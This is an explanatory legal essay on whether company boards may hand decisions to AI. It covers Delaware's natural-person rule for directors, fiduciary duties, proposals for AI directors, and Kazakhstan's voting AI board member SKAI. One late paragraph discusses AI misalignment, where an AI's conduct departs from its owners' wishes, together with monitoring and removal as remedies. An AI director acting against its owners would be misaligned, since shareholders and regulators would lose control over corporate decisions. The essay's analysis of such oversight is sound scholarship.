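# Directors' non-delegable duties and whether boards can hand decisions to AI

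## How boards govern companies and what directors owe

Does the law allow a company's board of directors to let an artificial intelligence (AI) system make its decisions? Most of the rules that bear on this question are older than the technology. Legislatures and courts made them for human directors who hire managers, take advice and sometimes leave too much to others. Each American state has its own corporate law. Delaware's matters most because most large US companies incorporate there. Its corporate statute is the Delaware General Corporation Law (DGCL).

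### Who runs a corporation

Shareholders (called stockholders in the Delaware statute) put money into a corporation but do not run it, according to Open Casebook, a collection of law teaching texts. They elect the directors and can usually remove them. The directors, acting together as the board, hold the power to manage the company. Officers, such as the chief executive (CEO), run it from day to day. Some large steps, such as a merger, need a shareholder vote, but shareholders have no right to give the managers orders.

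A fight over the New England grocery chain Market Basket shows how authority runs from shareholders to the board to the CEO. Arthur T. Demoulas had run the business profitably for years and owned a little under 30% of the shares, while his three sisters together held a majority. The sisters wanted a CEO who would answer to the board. Over about five years, they replaced his allies on the five-member board with three outside directors. Those directors, rather than the sisters, suspended him in 2025 and later fired him. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas* (2026) upheld both decisions.

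The board's power comes from section 141(a) of the DGCL. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* provides that a corporation's business and affairs "shall be managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". A board that meets a few times a year could not run ninety supermarkets, but the words "or under the direction of" allow it to leave that work to others so long as it directs them.

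Other parts of the same statute let the board delegate its work. The board may set up committees of directors and give them nearly all of its powers, though a committee cannot change the bylaws or approve a merger that shareholders must vote on. The bylaws or a board resolution sets the officers' titles and duties. Directors may also rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and outside experts. In a large company, most decisions about prices, purchases and hiring therefore never come before the board, and the wording of section 141(a) does not require a human to make each of them. A retailer whose software sets its prices overnight, for example, already runs part of its business without a human making each decision.

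The board keeps control of the company's direction. *The Delaware Way*, the state's guide to its corporate law, lists long-term plans and strategies among the board's decisions, along with the hiring and firing of executives. The one exception is that a company's charter, its founding document, may assign the board's powers to some other "person or persons". When the legislature wrote that phrase, few readers would have taken it to include software.

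### Care, loyalty and the benefit of the doubt

Directors owe the company and its shareholders fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act for someone else's benefit. Delaware law has two main ones.

The duty of care governs how directors make decisions. They must inform themselves of the material facts and then act prudently. According to *The Delaware Way*, they need not read everything, but they should critically examine what management gives them. A court will look at how long they had, what they read and whether they sought expert advice. A board that approved a billion-dollar takeover in an hour, without asking how the price was set, would risk a breach. Directors violate the duty only if they are grossly negligent, meaning that they depart drastically from what a careful fiduciary would do.

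The duty of loyalty requires directors to put the company's interests ahead of their own. A director who had the company buy her own land at an inflated price would breach it. Loyalty also includes good faith, so a director who knowingly has the company break the law to raise its profits is disloyal even if she gains nothing herself. Delaware courts also treat a conscious disregard of one's duties as bad faith. This matters a good deal for AI, because a director who leaves everything to a machine will seldom be stealing from the company, and the complaint against her will be that she knowingly failed to do her job.

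The business judgment rule protects directors by presuming that they acted on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest. Unless a challenger rebuts that presumption, the court leaves the decision alone, even if it turned out badly. In the Market Basket case, Demoulas objected that the directors had acted on rumours of a planned employee walkout and should have investigated before suspending him. The Delaware Court of Chancery replied that deciding how much to find out before acting is itself a business judgment. Vice Chancellor J. Travis Laster, who decided the case, described review under the rule as "something as close to non-review as our law contemplates".

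A board that decided, after some thought, to trust an AI system with a class of decisions could make the same reply. Montagnani and Passador (2026) think this should trouble courts. Judges defer to boards on the assumption that a human weighed the matter under uncertainty, but they argue that in some companies algorithms now effectively determine the outcome. This is a good argument about the rule's purpose, but it is less help to a shareholder in court, who must still rebut the presumption with evidence of a conflict of interest, bad faith or gross carelessness.

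Even if the shareholder proves gross carelessness, an exculpation clause in the company's charter may free the directors from paying damages. Section 102(b)(7), in the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter I. Formation*, allows such clauses for breaches of the duty of care, but not for disloyalty, acts not in good faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gains. A clause can also protect officers, though not against claims brought by the company or on its behalf. Facebook's charter has such a clause, so its directors faced no personal liability when a pension fund accused them of negotiating a share plan carelessly.

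Exculpation removes only money damages, so a shareholder who acts in time can still ask a court to block a careless decision. *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors (2023)*, a practitioners' guide, explains that a corporation may change directors' duties only where a statute allows it, so a company cannot simply write those duties out of its charter. The guide also describes how Delaware courts test a board's act twice, asking whether the board had the legal power to do it and then whether the directors used that power in keeping with their duties. By the time of the Market Basket trial, nobody disputed the legal validity of what the directors had done, and the case concerned only their duties. A resolution giving authority to an AI system would face both tests.

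### How a shareholder sues for the company

When directors harm a company, the claim against them belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. That would leave directors in charge of lawsuits against themselves. The law addresses this conflict through the derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company.

Before filing, however, the shareholder must either demand that the board bring the case or set out specific facts showing that a demand would be futile. The Delaware Supreme Court settled how courts judge futility in *United Food and Commercial Workers Union v. Zuckerberg* (2021). In 2016 Facebook's board had approved a change to its shares that would have let Mark Zuckerberg sell most of his stock and keep voting control. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan shortly before trial, after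 spending more than $20 million on its defence. It also paid the shareholders' lawyers more than $68 million. A pension fund then brought a derivative suit to recover that money from the directors, without first making a demand on the board.

The court now asks of each director whether she gained a material personal benefit from the alleged misconduct, whether she faces a substantial likelihood of liability for it, and whether she lacks independence from someone who received such a benefit or faces such a likelihood. If the answer to any of these is yes for at least half the board, the court excuses the demand. Facebook had nine directors. The company did not defend the impartiality of three of them, and the fund conceded that two others were impartial, so the fund needed to disqualify two of the remaining four. It failed on three of the four, and the court dismissed the suit.

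That result depended largely on exculpation. Facebook's charter shielded its directors from damages for carelessness, so an accusation of carelessness did not put them at risk, and they therefore kept control of the company's claim. The court accepted that an impartial board might turn down even a claim that was likely to succeed. A shareholder who believes that the board of a company with such a clause approved an AI system's plan without proper scrutiny would face the same obstacle. Unless she can point to a conflict of interest or to facts suggesting bad faith, her derivative suit for damages will probably end before anyone gives evidence about how the board used the system.

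### Why Delaware's rules travel

The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* counts over two-thirds of the Fortune 500, *Fortune* magazine's list of the largest US companies by revenue, as Delaware companies. It also gives a total of 2.28 million entities, but only about 426,000 are corporations. Most of the rest are limited liability companies, which have a separate and much more flexible statute. In early 2025 there was talk of companies leaving the state. Spotlight Delaware (2026), a local news outlet, reported the secretary of state's view that the anxiety had since "mellowed", and the number of registered entities rose by about 130,000 over the year.

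Under the internal affairs rule, the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a company, its directors, its officers and its shareholders, so Delaware law governs these relations in a Delaware corporation even if it operates elsewhere. Justice Holland (2005) explained why for the Delaware Supreme Court in *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc*. Examen, a Delaware corporation, wanted to merge. An investor that held 83% of its preferred shares invoked a California statute that imposed California's rules on outside companies with more than half their business and more than half their voting shares in the state. Those rules would have given the preferred shareholders a separate vote, which the investor could have used to block the merger. The court applied Delaware law and refused the separate vote. Had it ruled otherwise, a company's governing law might have changed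 from year to year with its sales and its shareholders, and directors would not have known which standards they had to meet.

The rule does not cover a company's contracts with outsiders or injuries to them. If a Delaware company based in Texas lets an AI system choose its strategy, courts apply Delaware law to decide whether the directors failed their shareholders. But a Texan injured by the system's decisions can sue under whatever law ordinarily covers the injury. A company that finds Delaware's limits on its board too strict could reincorporate in a state with looser ones, and that state's law would then govern its directors' duties wherever in the country it operated.

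### Three ways to hand over a decision

"Letting AI decide" can mean different things in law. For example, a retailer's board might be considering whether to close a third of its shops.

In Delaware, the board could not seat an AI system as a director with a vote on the closures, because section 141(b) requires every director to be a natural person, that is, a human being. A board of human directors who always voted as the software recommended would still meet this requirement.

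A board might also keep its human members and give an AI agent authority to act. An AI agent is a system that acts towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Such an agent could choose which shops to close, end the leases and dismiss the staff. Section 141(a) applies here too, and courts distinguish between delegating a task, which is lawful, and abdicating a judgment that belongs to the board. Mondaq's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Controversial Moelis Decision* notes that, since 2024, the DGCL has made clear that management contracts handing board-level authority to an officer or agent remain subject to section 141(a). An agent that closes individual shops within a budget and plan set by the board looks much like a regional manager. An agent that decides whether the company should have shops at all would be harder to defend, particularly if the directors kept no practical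 means of overruling it.

Lastly, the directors might ask an AI system what to do, read its answer and vote for it. The decision is then formally theirs, and the duty of care and section 141(e) apply. Section 141(e) protects directors who rely in good faith on information from the company's own people or on experts chosen with reasonable care. *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) stresses that this protection does not cover blind reliance.

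Boards have clearly begun to use AI for advice. Morrison (2026), in *AI*, reports a survey of 104 directors of US public companies in which 82% had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. They mostly used it to learn about technical topics, prepare for meetings, compare competitors and summarise papers, and 54% said their company had no policy on such use. Cooper and Morrison (2026), in *How boards are using AI today*, surveyed companies instead, and most respondents were unsure whether their directors used such tools. The two results would be consistent if many directors use AI on their own initiative, and 49% of those in the first survey said that publicly available tools were in use for board work. Using AI to summarise papers is very different from letting it choose a strategy. But a handover through advice is the hardest kind for an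 outsider to detect, because the minutes of a meeting may look the same whether the directors debated a recommendation or simply adopted it.

The former Delaware chief justice Leo Strine (2025), in *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, wants human judgment to ultimately drive corporate decisions, but he also describes investors pressing companies for quick profits. A firm whose rivals gain by letting software decide may feel it has to do the same. Directors' duties are one of the legal rules that might restrain it, and so keep people in control of what large companies do.

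## Why a director must be a human being

Section 141(b) of the Delaware General Corporation Law keeps AI systems off Delaware boards by requiring a board to have one or more members, "each of whom shall be a natural person". A company's charter or bylaws may add qualifications, such as owning shares, but the section does not allow them to remove this requirement.

The rule excludes companies as well as software, and for lawyers it has mostly come up when a client asked whether one company could sit on another's board. According to *Why Your Next Director Might Not Be An LLC*, a post on a California corporate law blog, the statutes of California, Delaware and Nevada all require directors to be natural persons, and Nevada also sets a minimum age of 18. The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many other states follow, requires directors to be individuals, which Möslein notes in *Robots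 in the Boardroom* the Act defines as natural persons.

Directors must also cast their own votes. A shareholder may vote as she pleases and may appoint a proxy to vote for her. American courts have long refused to let directors use proxies, because a director owes the company her own judgment, formed after hearing her colleagues. Delaware's rules on meetings fit this idea. The board acts by a majority of the directors present, and those who join by telephone count as present only if all participants can hear one another. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing or electronically.

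Section 141(f) comes fairly close to allowing a proxy. It lets a director instruct an agent that her consent to an action will take effect up to 60 days later, including when a specified event happens. She could perhaps consent now to the purchase of a rival if an AI system's valuation of it falls below a stated figure. But she would be agreeing to a particular purchase, she could revoke her consent until it took effect, and all the other directors would have to consent too. A standing instruction to vote according to the software's output would in effect be a proxy.

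### Britain, Germany and boards that admit companies

Britain has a looser rule. Section 155 of the Companies Act 2006 requires only one director to be a natural person, and the others may be companies. Corporate directors could therefore outvote a company's only human director. Parliament passed a ban on corporate directors in 2015, with room for exceptions, but no government has brought it into force. According to Mondaq's *Directors and ECCTA 2023*, ministers have yet to set a date for the restrictions. Mishcon de Reya's *Companies House reform* also lists their timing as unclear, although the previous government meant to introduce them alongside other company law reforms.

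Some of those reforms have arrived. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* added a section to the Companies Act that bars individuals from acting as directors until their identity is verified. Each director must complete the process personally. The checks began on 18 November 2025, but checks on corporate directors will start later, according to the government's *Notice served on bogus directors as Companies House changes come into force*. By the end of June 2026, only 55% of directors had given Companies House, the company registrar, a verified identity, according to Law Debenture's *Millions of directors still unverified* (2026). The checks make it harder to invent a human director as cover for a machine, but they do not stop a real person from voting as a machine recommends.

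Germany is stricter. Under section 76(3) of its Stock Corporation Act, only natural persons with full legal capacity may sit on the management board, which runs the company. A similar rule covers the GmbH, the German private limited company. Möslein reports that litigants have challenged such rules, arguing that companies too have a constitutional right to pursue a trade, and that the Constitutional Court upheld a comparable provision. European Union law also requires bank directors to be of "sufficiently good repute", and Möslein doubts that a machine could acquire a reputation in this sense.

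Liechtenstein, by contrast, allows a legal entity to be a director. Rhee (2024) notes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that Hong Kong allows this only in private companies that also have at least one human director. Even then, a human representative has to attend and vote for the entity. Möslein thinks an AI system might hold such a seat if some country's law let it operate inside a company of its own, but when he wrote, he knew of no machine that was legally a director.

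In *The rise of AI board members*, an article for the International Bar Association, Bana and Julka (2026) find that most jurisdictions require human directors and confine AI to advising or observing, although in 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund announced a voting AI board member.

### Officers

The rule for officers is looser, which is odd because they handle much more of a company's business than directors do. Delaware's section 142 requires a corporation to have officers, one of whom must record the proceedings of meetings, but it does not require them to be natural persons. It refers only to a "person" who may hold several offices.

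California's statute is similar, and its definition of "person" leaves some room for argument. According to a post on JD Supra, a legal news site, the California code says that "person" includes a corporation as well as a natural person. California courts usually read "includes" as widening a definition, so the list may not be complete, and the post concludes that a "President AI" is perhaps possible. Nevada's statute rules this out by requiring all officers to be natural persons. The Model Act also reserves its offices for individuals.

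Rhee writes as if officers everywhere had to be human. That is right for Nevada and the Model Act, but the Delaware and California statutes don't go that far. Even in those two states, an AI system would first have to count as some kind of person, and no court is likely to decide that it does from the word "includes" alone. A company that wanted an AI system as chief executive would be safer appointing a human and having the system do the work.

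### What the rule leaves open

The natural-person rule and the bar on proxies determine who can be a director and who casts the vote, but they do not restrict how a director forms her opinion. A Delaware board may have a single member, and if it has several, the charter may give one of them more votes than the rest. At minimum, section 141(b) requires one human being with a vote, and she does not breach it by agreeing with an AI system every time. She may still breach her duties of care and loyalty, which are tested separately.

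A corporation may even be able to do without a board, since section 141(a) allows exceptions in the statute or the charter, but scholars disagree about how far a charter can go. According to Rhee, Lynn LoPucki argues that corporate law does not require natural persons to manage a corporation because it does not require a board. Rhee thinks a charter may narrow the board's powers, but only a close corporation, a type meant for companies with few shareholders, may abolish the board and let its shareholders manage. He asks what purpose the natural-person rule would serve if any company could abolish its board with a clause in its charter.

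LoPucki's reading does not fit easily with the wording that lets a charter give the board's powers to other persons. The Delaware courts have not decided the point. Even on his view, the software would need to be a person.

Kelley (2026), in *Codifying Command*, suggests three ways to bring AI into boards under existing law: a power of attorney, a corporate "wrapper" around the system, and bylaws that delegate decisions to it. None of them looks safe in Delaware. A power of attorney to cast a director's vote conflicts with the bar on proxies. A wrapper is an entity, and section 141(b) excludes entities as well as software from board seats. Section 141(a) allows exceptions in the statute or the charter, so a bylaw is the wrong place to take power away from the board. Kelley's larger aim, though, is to change the statute so that AI systems can join human directors with full decision-making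 authority.

### The case for changing the rule

In an older proposal, from 2014, Stephen Bainbridge and Todd Henderson argued that a corporation should be free to hire a specialised firm, a "board service provider", to do the board's work. The idea has a precedent, since partnerships and limited liability companies can already have a company as their manager.

Li (2024), in *Artificial Fiduciaries*, starts from an earlier proposal but thinks it did not solve the problem of director independence. Outside directors are supposed to check management, but decades of reform have not made them reliably independent. Li would therefore let AI systems serve as independent directors alongside humans. Heminway (2026), in *Bots as Corporate Directors?*, describes these AI directors as a minority on the board that would function "between a human fiduciary and a tool". Companies could train them on past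 decisions. A statute would set a minimum number of human directors, fix the terms and voting rights of the AI directors, and let shareholders bring claims against the AI directors.

Resnick, in *The Independence Illusion*, defends Li by questioning the independence of human directors. Management usually approves the people who are meant to monitor it, and directors belong to the same social circles as the executives. When Jack Dorsey's company Block paid $300 million for Tidal, a struggling music service owned by his friend Jay-Z, the court called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but dismissed the shareholders' suit because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. In another case, the Delaware Supreme Court found that shared ownership of a private aeroplane was a disqualifying tie. Resnick sees little consistency in this, and argues that a machine has no friends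 to please and no career to protect. He answers the objection that AI systems carry their designers' biases by saying that people can test and correct these systems, unlike friendships.

This is a fair criticism of human boards, but Resnick's own reasoning about selection applies to machines too. Somebody has to choose the AI director, write its instructions, decide which documents it receives and renew the contract. In most companies that would be management, unless the law gave the job to someone else. Making the system easy to correct doesn't help, since anyone who can correct it can also bias it. Li sees the problem and wants impartial coders, impartial people to hire them, and procedures for selecting and evaluating the system. Those safeguards would have to work much better than the existing rules on independent directors, which Li and Resnick both think have failed.

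Daeenabi (2025), in *Beyond Human Oversight*, puts more weight on freedom of contract. He would make AI directors optional and allow companies to be directors too. On that principle, shareholders who want a machine on their board should be free to appoint one. One objection is that a large corporation can harm people other than its shareholders. A bank's customers and a manufacturer's neighbours did not choose the company's directors, so the shareholders' consent cannot justify risks to them.

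Rhee takes this problem seriously, although he begins from a bolder premise than the others. He argues that once AI has self-awareness, agency and general intelligence, the law could make it a legal person, as it has long done with business firms. The AI would then manage a firm in its own right instead of being part of the firm's property. He thinks this could create considerable value, and he would permit it in private firms that are not corporations. He would keep the present ban on AI directors and officers in corporations, because corporations have too great an effect on society. He would also bar AI managers from any other firm that grew large, and suggests limits of $10 billion in assets, $1 billion in net assets and 5,000 employees.

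Rhee's compromise would still let a corporation with a human board own noncorporate subsidiaries that AI manages, which he accepts as a way for corporations to share in the benefits. But if a group put most of its operations into such subsidiaries, each below his limits, the parent corporation would satisfy the rule while people made few of the group's decisions.

### Who would answer for a breach

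A human director who breaches her duties may have to pay damages. An AI system owns nothing, and Möslein doubts that liability would influence a machine that cannot suffer a financial loss. Performance pay would be just as useless. Li proposes a right to bring claims against AI directors, but it would be worth little unless someone else would pay the damages. Rhee therefore makes capital or insurance a condition of letting AI manage a firm.

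Insurance would compensate the victims, but any deterrent effect would fall on the company or supplier that paid the premiums. However, human directors seldom pay damages for carelessness either, because exculpation clauses protect them. The threat of damages matters mainly for disloyalty, and Möslein and Rhee both expect less disloyalty from a machine, which would not benefit from stealing money.

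It is harder to say whether such a machine would be loyal. Delaware courts have so far always found a human being behind a legal entity. In *USACafes* (1991), which Rhee discusses, a corporation managed a partnership and agreed to sell the partnership's assets. The investors alleged that the price was too low and that the buyer had won over the corporation's directors with side payments. Formally, only the corporation owed the investors a duty, but the Court of Chancery let them sue its directors as well. A fully autonomous AI manager would have no human being behind it.

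Rhee replies that fiduciary duty, despite its moral language, comes down to fairly simple rules: take care, avoid conflicts of interest, obey the law, and do not enrich yourself. A machine could follow these rules, and might do so better than people because it has no greed or ambition. Li similarly argues that an AI should be judged by whether it achieves what fiduciary law is meant to achieve, regardless of how it works internally.

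This works well enough for self-dealing but less well for good faith, since it is unclear what would count as an AI system consciously disregarding its duty. A court would probably have to judge the system's output against some standard instead, as Li proposes for the duty of care. That would be a different duty, and possibly a stricter one, because the business judgment rule shields human directors from liability for many honest mistakes.

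The absence of greed does not guarantee loyalty either. In a later chapter, Rhee (2026, *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*) treats misalignment, where an AI's conduct departs from what the owners wanted, as a separate problem. He would have owners contract for fiduciary duties, monitor the system closely and keep the power to remove it. Möslein expected legal control to shift to before a machine's appointment, because an analysis of its code would show whether it would obey the law. However, he warned that control by state agencies could endanger companies' freedom to run their business. Such an analysis of code may be possible for software that follows written rules, but nobody can predict the conduct of a system trained on data by reading its code in the same way.

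Rhee himself opposes using AI to manage corporations. He calls machine managers a "moral blackbox" and cites Johnson & Johnson's decision in 1982 to withdraw all its Tylenol, at great cost, after a criminal had poisoned some of it. He also thinks the public needs to see human faces when a company does serious wrong, as it did after the accounting fraud at Enron. This argument is partly about feelings, but disgrace also affects behaviour. A human director who fears for her reputation may refuse to go along with a fraud even when she expects no personal financial liability.

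An AI director could be removed. Shareholders with a majority of the votes can already dismiss most directors without giving a reason, and Rhee wants mandatory rules for the quick removal of AI managers. It is less clear what counts as the same AI director. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that any route to accountability depends on first establishing which AI did what. If shareholders dismiss an AI director and the company later installs a copy of the same model under another name, it is unclear whether the copy is the same director. The same problem arises if the supplier replaces the model halfway through its term. Disqualification and Britain's identity checks both depend on a director being one continuing person, and software has no clear equivalent.

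The AI's supplier creates a further difficulty. ZwillGen, a law firm, notes that disloyalty in an AI system would come from how its makers built it, such as the targets they trained it to pursue, and that the developer owes its duties to its own shareholders rather than to the people who rely on the product. *Agents Aren't Agents* adds that developers, hosts and providers each control part of an AI agent, which makes it less clear who is responsible for what it does. A popular model might also end up on the boards of competing companies.

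The law could respond by making the supplier answerable. Resnick points out that Congress brought auditors inside the system of liability after Enron, and he sees AI directors as a similar case. But if a supplier must insure the AI director, answer for its errors and keep it free of conflicts, the supplier is doing the job Bainbridge and Henderson wanted to give to a firm. It might be simpler to let the firm be a director and use whatever software it likes. That reform would not require a theory of machine loyalty, and shareholders could sue a defendant with assets and a reputation to lose.

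Bruner (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Boards and the Future of Delaware Corporate Law*, thought that predictions of AI displacing directors exaggerated the technology and overlooked obstacles in legal doctrine. The criticism about technology has held up badly, but the legal obstacles remain. Heminway, writing in October 2026, was not persuaded by Li either. She would not seek an AI colleague for the boards she serves on or advises, and she thinks many questions need answers first. But she also observes that directors already rely on public AI tools not designed for boards, and asks how different this is from what Li has in mind. One difference in Li's favour is that an AI director's vote would appear in the minutes and the legislature could attach duties to it, whereas if a director takes her opinion from a chatbot, the minutes show only an ordinary human vote.

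## AI systems announced as board members

Since 2014 several companies have announced that an AI system has joined their board. In most cases the system was an adviser or a board observer, meaning that it attended meetings but was not a director and had no vote. The main exception is SKAI, which the government of Kazakhstan elected to the board of the country's sovereign wealth fund in September 2025, even though Kazakh law, like Delaware's, allows only natural persons to be directors.

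### VITAL, Alicia T. and Aiden Insight

In May 2014 the press reported that Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm in Hong Kong, had appointed an algorithm called VITAL (Validating Investment Tool for Advancing Life Sciences) to its board, where it would vote on investments as the human members did. VITAL automated part of the research that investors do before a deal and searched past data for trends that a person reading the headline figures might miss. Möslein notes that it helped the firm approve two investments, in Insilico Medicine, which uses computers to look for drugs against ageing, and in Pathway Pharmaceuticals, which selects cancer therapies for individual patients.

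VITAL never became a director under Hong Kong law, and at first it did not have an equal vote on all the firm's financial decisions. Dmitry Kaminskiy, the partner who created it, later said that the human directors treated it as a board member "with observer status". Someone else at the firm told a reporter that it was "not what you'd call AI at this stage". But in 2025 Fergana, a news agency that covers Central Asia, still described Deep Knowledge Ventures as the first company to appoint AI officially to its board, with a right to vote.

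We can infer little about VITAL's influence from its lack of a board seat. Partners who agreed never to invest without an algorithm's approval would give it a veto over the firm's main business, even if it had no title.

Tieto, a Finnish IT company, appointed an AI system called Alicia T. to the leadership of a new data division in October 2016. Fergana lists Alicia T. alongside VITAL, but a division's leaders are part of management, not the board, so the appointment did not test the rules on directors.

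International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi, described its system's role more carefully. In 2024 it created the post of AI observer on its board for Aiden Insight, which runs on technology from the Abu Dhabi company G42, developed in collaboration with Microsoft. The announcement described a "non-voting observer" that would attend board meetings, analyse data, assess risks, support strategic planning, track innovation and monitor ethics and compliance (quoted in *AI & Boards*, Dunshee, 2024). *AI Joins Samruk-Kazyna's Board Of Directors* (Ospanov, 2025) adds that the system follows the discussion as it happens, picks out the main themes and offers data and proposals. In 2025 IHC brought out a second version, which runs on the group's own computers and can analyse its whole portfolio of assets.

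Aiden's legal position is simple because the directors still cast every vote and answer for the result. But an observer that supplies proposals during a debate may well affect the outcome more than a director who votes without speaking. An observer also owes shareholders none of a director's duties, so shareholders have to rely on the directors' willingness to question its output.

Two later announcements came from companies that sell AI. In 2024 Realbotix, an American maker of humanoid robots, appointed its robot Arya as an adviser to its own board. The company had an obvious commercial reason to do so. In September 2025 the Russian company Komanda.AI presented what it called the first fully virtual board of directors. This product is a board only in name, since it gives strategic advice to client companies that have directors of their own.

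### Kazakhstan elects SKAI

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, manages the state's holdings in oil and gas, mining, railways, communications and energy. It has $96 billion in assets, according to *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* (Kemelova, 2026). The government owns all the shares and alone elects the board, which Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov chairs.

On 25 September 2025 the government removed Kanat Sharlapaev, an aide to the president, from the board of the sovereign wealth fund Samruk-Kazyna. The next day it elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence). Ospanov reports that the fund formally notified the stock exchange of the election and described SKAI as an independent director. On 2 October the fund presented the system to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. In *First in the Region* (2025), the fund introduced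 SKAI as the region's first digital independent board member with voting rights. Marabai (2025) reported at the time, in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?*, that SKAI would vote on strategic and financial matters.

SKAI uses a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM. The fund gave it all the board's documents since 2008, along with internal rules and outside regulations. It runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, a telecommunications company in the fund's portfolio, so the data stay in the country.

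That is an odd arrangement for an independent director, because the fund supplies SKAI's documents and a company in the fund's portfolio runs its hardware. The media analyst Vyacheslav Polovinko told Fergana that people would also write SKAI's prompts, and that the public would never learn the wording. He stressed that SKAI has only one vote and that people would still make the decisions. IT specialists who spoke to Fergana called the appointment a publicity stunt, although one thought such a system could be useful if the fund trained it on well-organised data.

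Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also uses the name SKAI for AI assistants that the fund is building in seven areas, including procurement, finance, investments and risk management, and plans to combine into one. It is unclear how much the board member will share with these tools. If management prepares a proposal with one part of SKAI and the board then consults another, the second opinion may be of little value.

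### What SKAI has done

SKAI first took part in a board meeting in October 2025, when the directors reviewed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year. The office of the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan describes the meeting in *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). The fund's chief executive, Nurlan Zhakupov, answered board members' questions about the efficiency of investment projects. After Bektenov stressed the importance of supporting domestic manufacturers, SKAI reported that the fund's purchases from them had grown by 75% in a year, from 411 billion to 721 billion tenge, and forecast that the fund would easily exceed its purchasing plan for the year.

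An employee with a spreadsheet could have reported the same figures, which reflect well on management. The figures also show that the number of domestic suppliers had fallen from 516 to 497, and an independent director might have asked why much more money was going to slightly fewer firms. According to the official account, SKAI forecast risks and produced reasoned recommendations and decisions on every agenda item, but the account does not record it raising this point.

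According to Birchall (2026) in *Bots in the boardroom*, Zhakupov has said that SKAI "voted on all the items" at this first meeting. That leaves open whether it has ever voted against the human members, which would be the best evidence that it acts independently.

The fund treats SKAI as a full member in its records. The attendance table in Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees* lists it with the human directors and shows that it attended six of the seven meetings held between its election and the end of 2025. The only explanation for absences is a general note that members missed meetings "for objective reasons".

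The Kazakhstan Stock Exchange (KASE) notice *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) put the board at six people after Sharlapaev's removal. In December the government added one human member, Yerbolat Dossayev, and KASE's *Changes in composition of the Board of Directors of Sovereign Welfare Fund* (2025) gave the new total as eight, which adds up only if SKAI was the seventh member. Dossayev left in March 2026, another official replaced him in April, and KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) again put the total at eight. Both later notices give the total as eight "people".

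The fund is less consistent about SKAI's independence. It announced SKAI as an independent member, but the chapter on Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors in its sustainability report lists SKAI only as a member. The chapter counts four independent directors among the eight members, all of them human. The fund may be tacitly admitting that a system it built and runs could not pass the usual tests of independence.

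The board decides by simple majority, so SKAI's vote could rarely change a result. When SKAI joined six human members, its vote could settle a matter only if they split three to three. With seven human members present, it can at most turn a four-to-three vote into a tie. Its analysis could matter more than its vote, because every other member may read it before deciding.

### The legal objection

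Under Article 54(1) of Kazakhstan's law on joint-stock companies, a member of the board "may only be a natural person". It also forbids board members to delegate their functions. Ospanov, a lawyer at the Central Asian firm Unicase, sees no exception that would cover SKAI. A special 2012 statute governs the fund and can override the general law, but the general law applies unless the statute sets a different rule. The statute has no rule on who can be a director.

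The Kazakhstan Association of Minority Shareholders raised the matter with the fund. In its written reply, the fund relied on article 8(1) of the special statute, under which the board consists of a chairperson and members elected by the sole shareholder. On this reading, the government may elect whomever or whatever it wants.

Ospanov replies that article 8(1) covers who elects the directors, not who may be one. If it overrode the general law, the government could also elect a company to the board. Kazakhstan's ordinary company law does not allow companies to be directors, although the Astana International Financial Centre, which has different rules, does. The fund's reading would also put in doubt the general law's requirements for independent directors, which likewise refer to a "person".

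The fund further weakens its case in its sustainability report, where it states that its criteria for choosing directors follow the joint-stock company law. It can hardly apply that law's criteria to its human directors and treat the most basic one as irrelevant to SKAI.

Article 54 does not give a sole owner the freedom to choose an unusual director, even if the owner ought to have it. The fund's position has some support, because a specific statute often prevails over a general one, and a sole owner who makes such a choice is mostly risking its own property. But this owner is a government, which holds the property for the country's citizens, and the fund also borrows from outside investors.

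Kazakhstan's financial regulator also considers the appointment a breach of national law, according to Birchall. SKAI kept its seat. The regulator was disagreeing with an appointment made by its own government, and its opinion is not a court judgment.

### Who signs the ballot?

Boards in Kazakhstan can make decisions without meeting, by collecting written absentee votes from their members. Samruk-Kazyna's board held 21 meetings in 2025, of which 16 were absentee votes and five took place in person. SKAI took part in six of the 21, so at least one of those was an absentee vote.

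An absentee vote is valid only if enough ballots for a quorum arrive by the deadline. Ospanov asks how SKAI could return a ballot. It cannot sign a document, so a human would presumably have to sign for it, and that person might be performing a director's functions on SKAI's behalf, which article 54(1) forbids. An electronic system might submit the answer without a signature, but people would still have to load the papers and configure the system. If the fund left out SKAI's ballot, it would have to decide whether to count SKAI when calculating the quorum.

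This would matter most if SKAI's vote had decided an outcome, which seems unlikely so far. Of the six human directors who served throughout 2025, five took part in all 21 meetings and the sixth in 19, so the board would normally have had a quorum and a majority without SKAI. A court could perhaps disregard SKAI's vote and let the decision stand, although Ospanov thinks the procedural doubts are serious enough that investors should protect themselves.

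Article 58 of the same law allows board members and shareholders to challenge a board decision in court. A board member who was absent or voted against the decision can do so if the board broke the required procedure. A shareholder can do so if the decision broke the law or the charter and harmed the rights or legitimate interests of the company or the shareholder. Samruk-Kazyna's only shareholder is the government, which would be challenging its own appointment. The only others who could bring a challenge under Article 58 are the human directors, all of whom the government elected and can remove.

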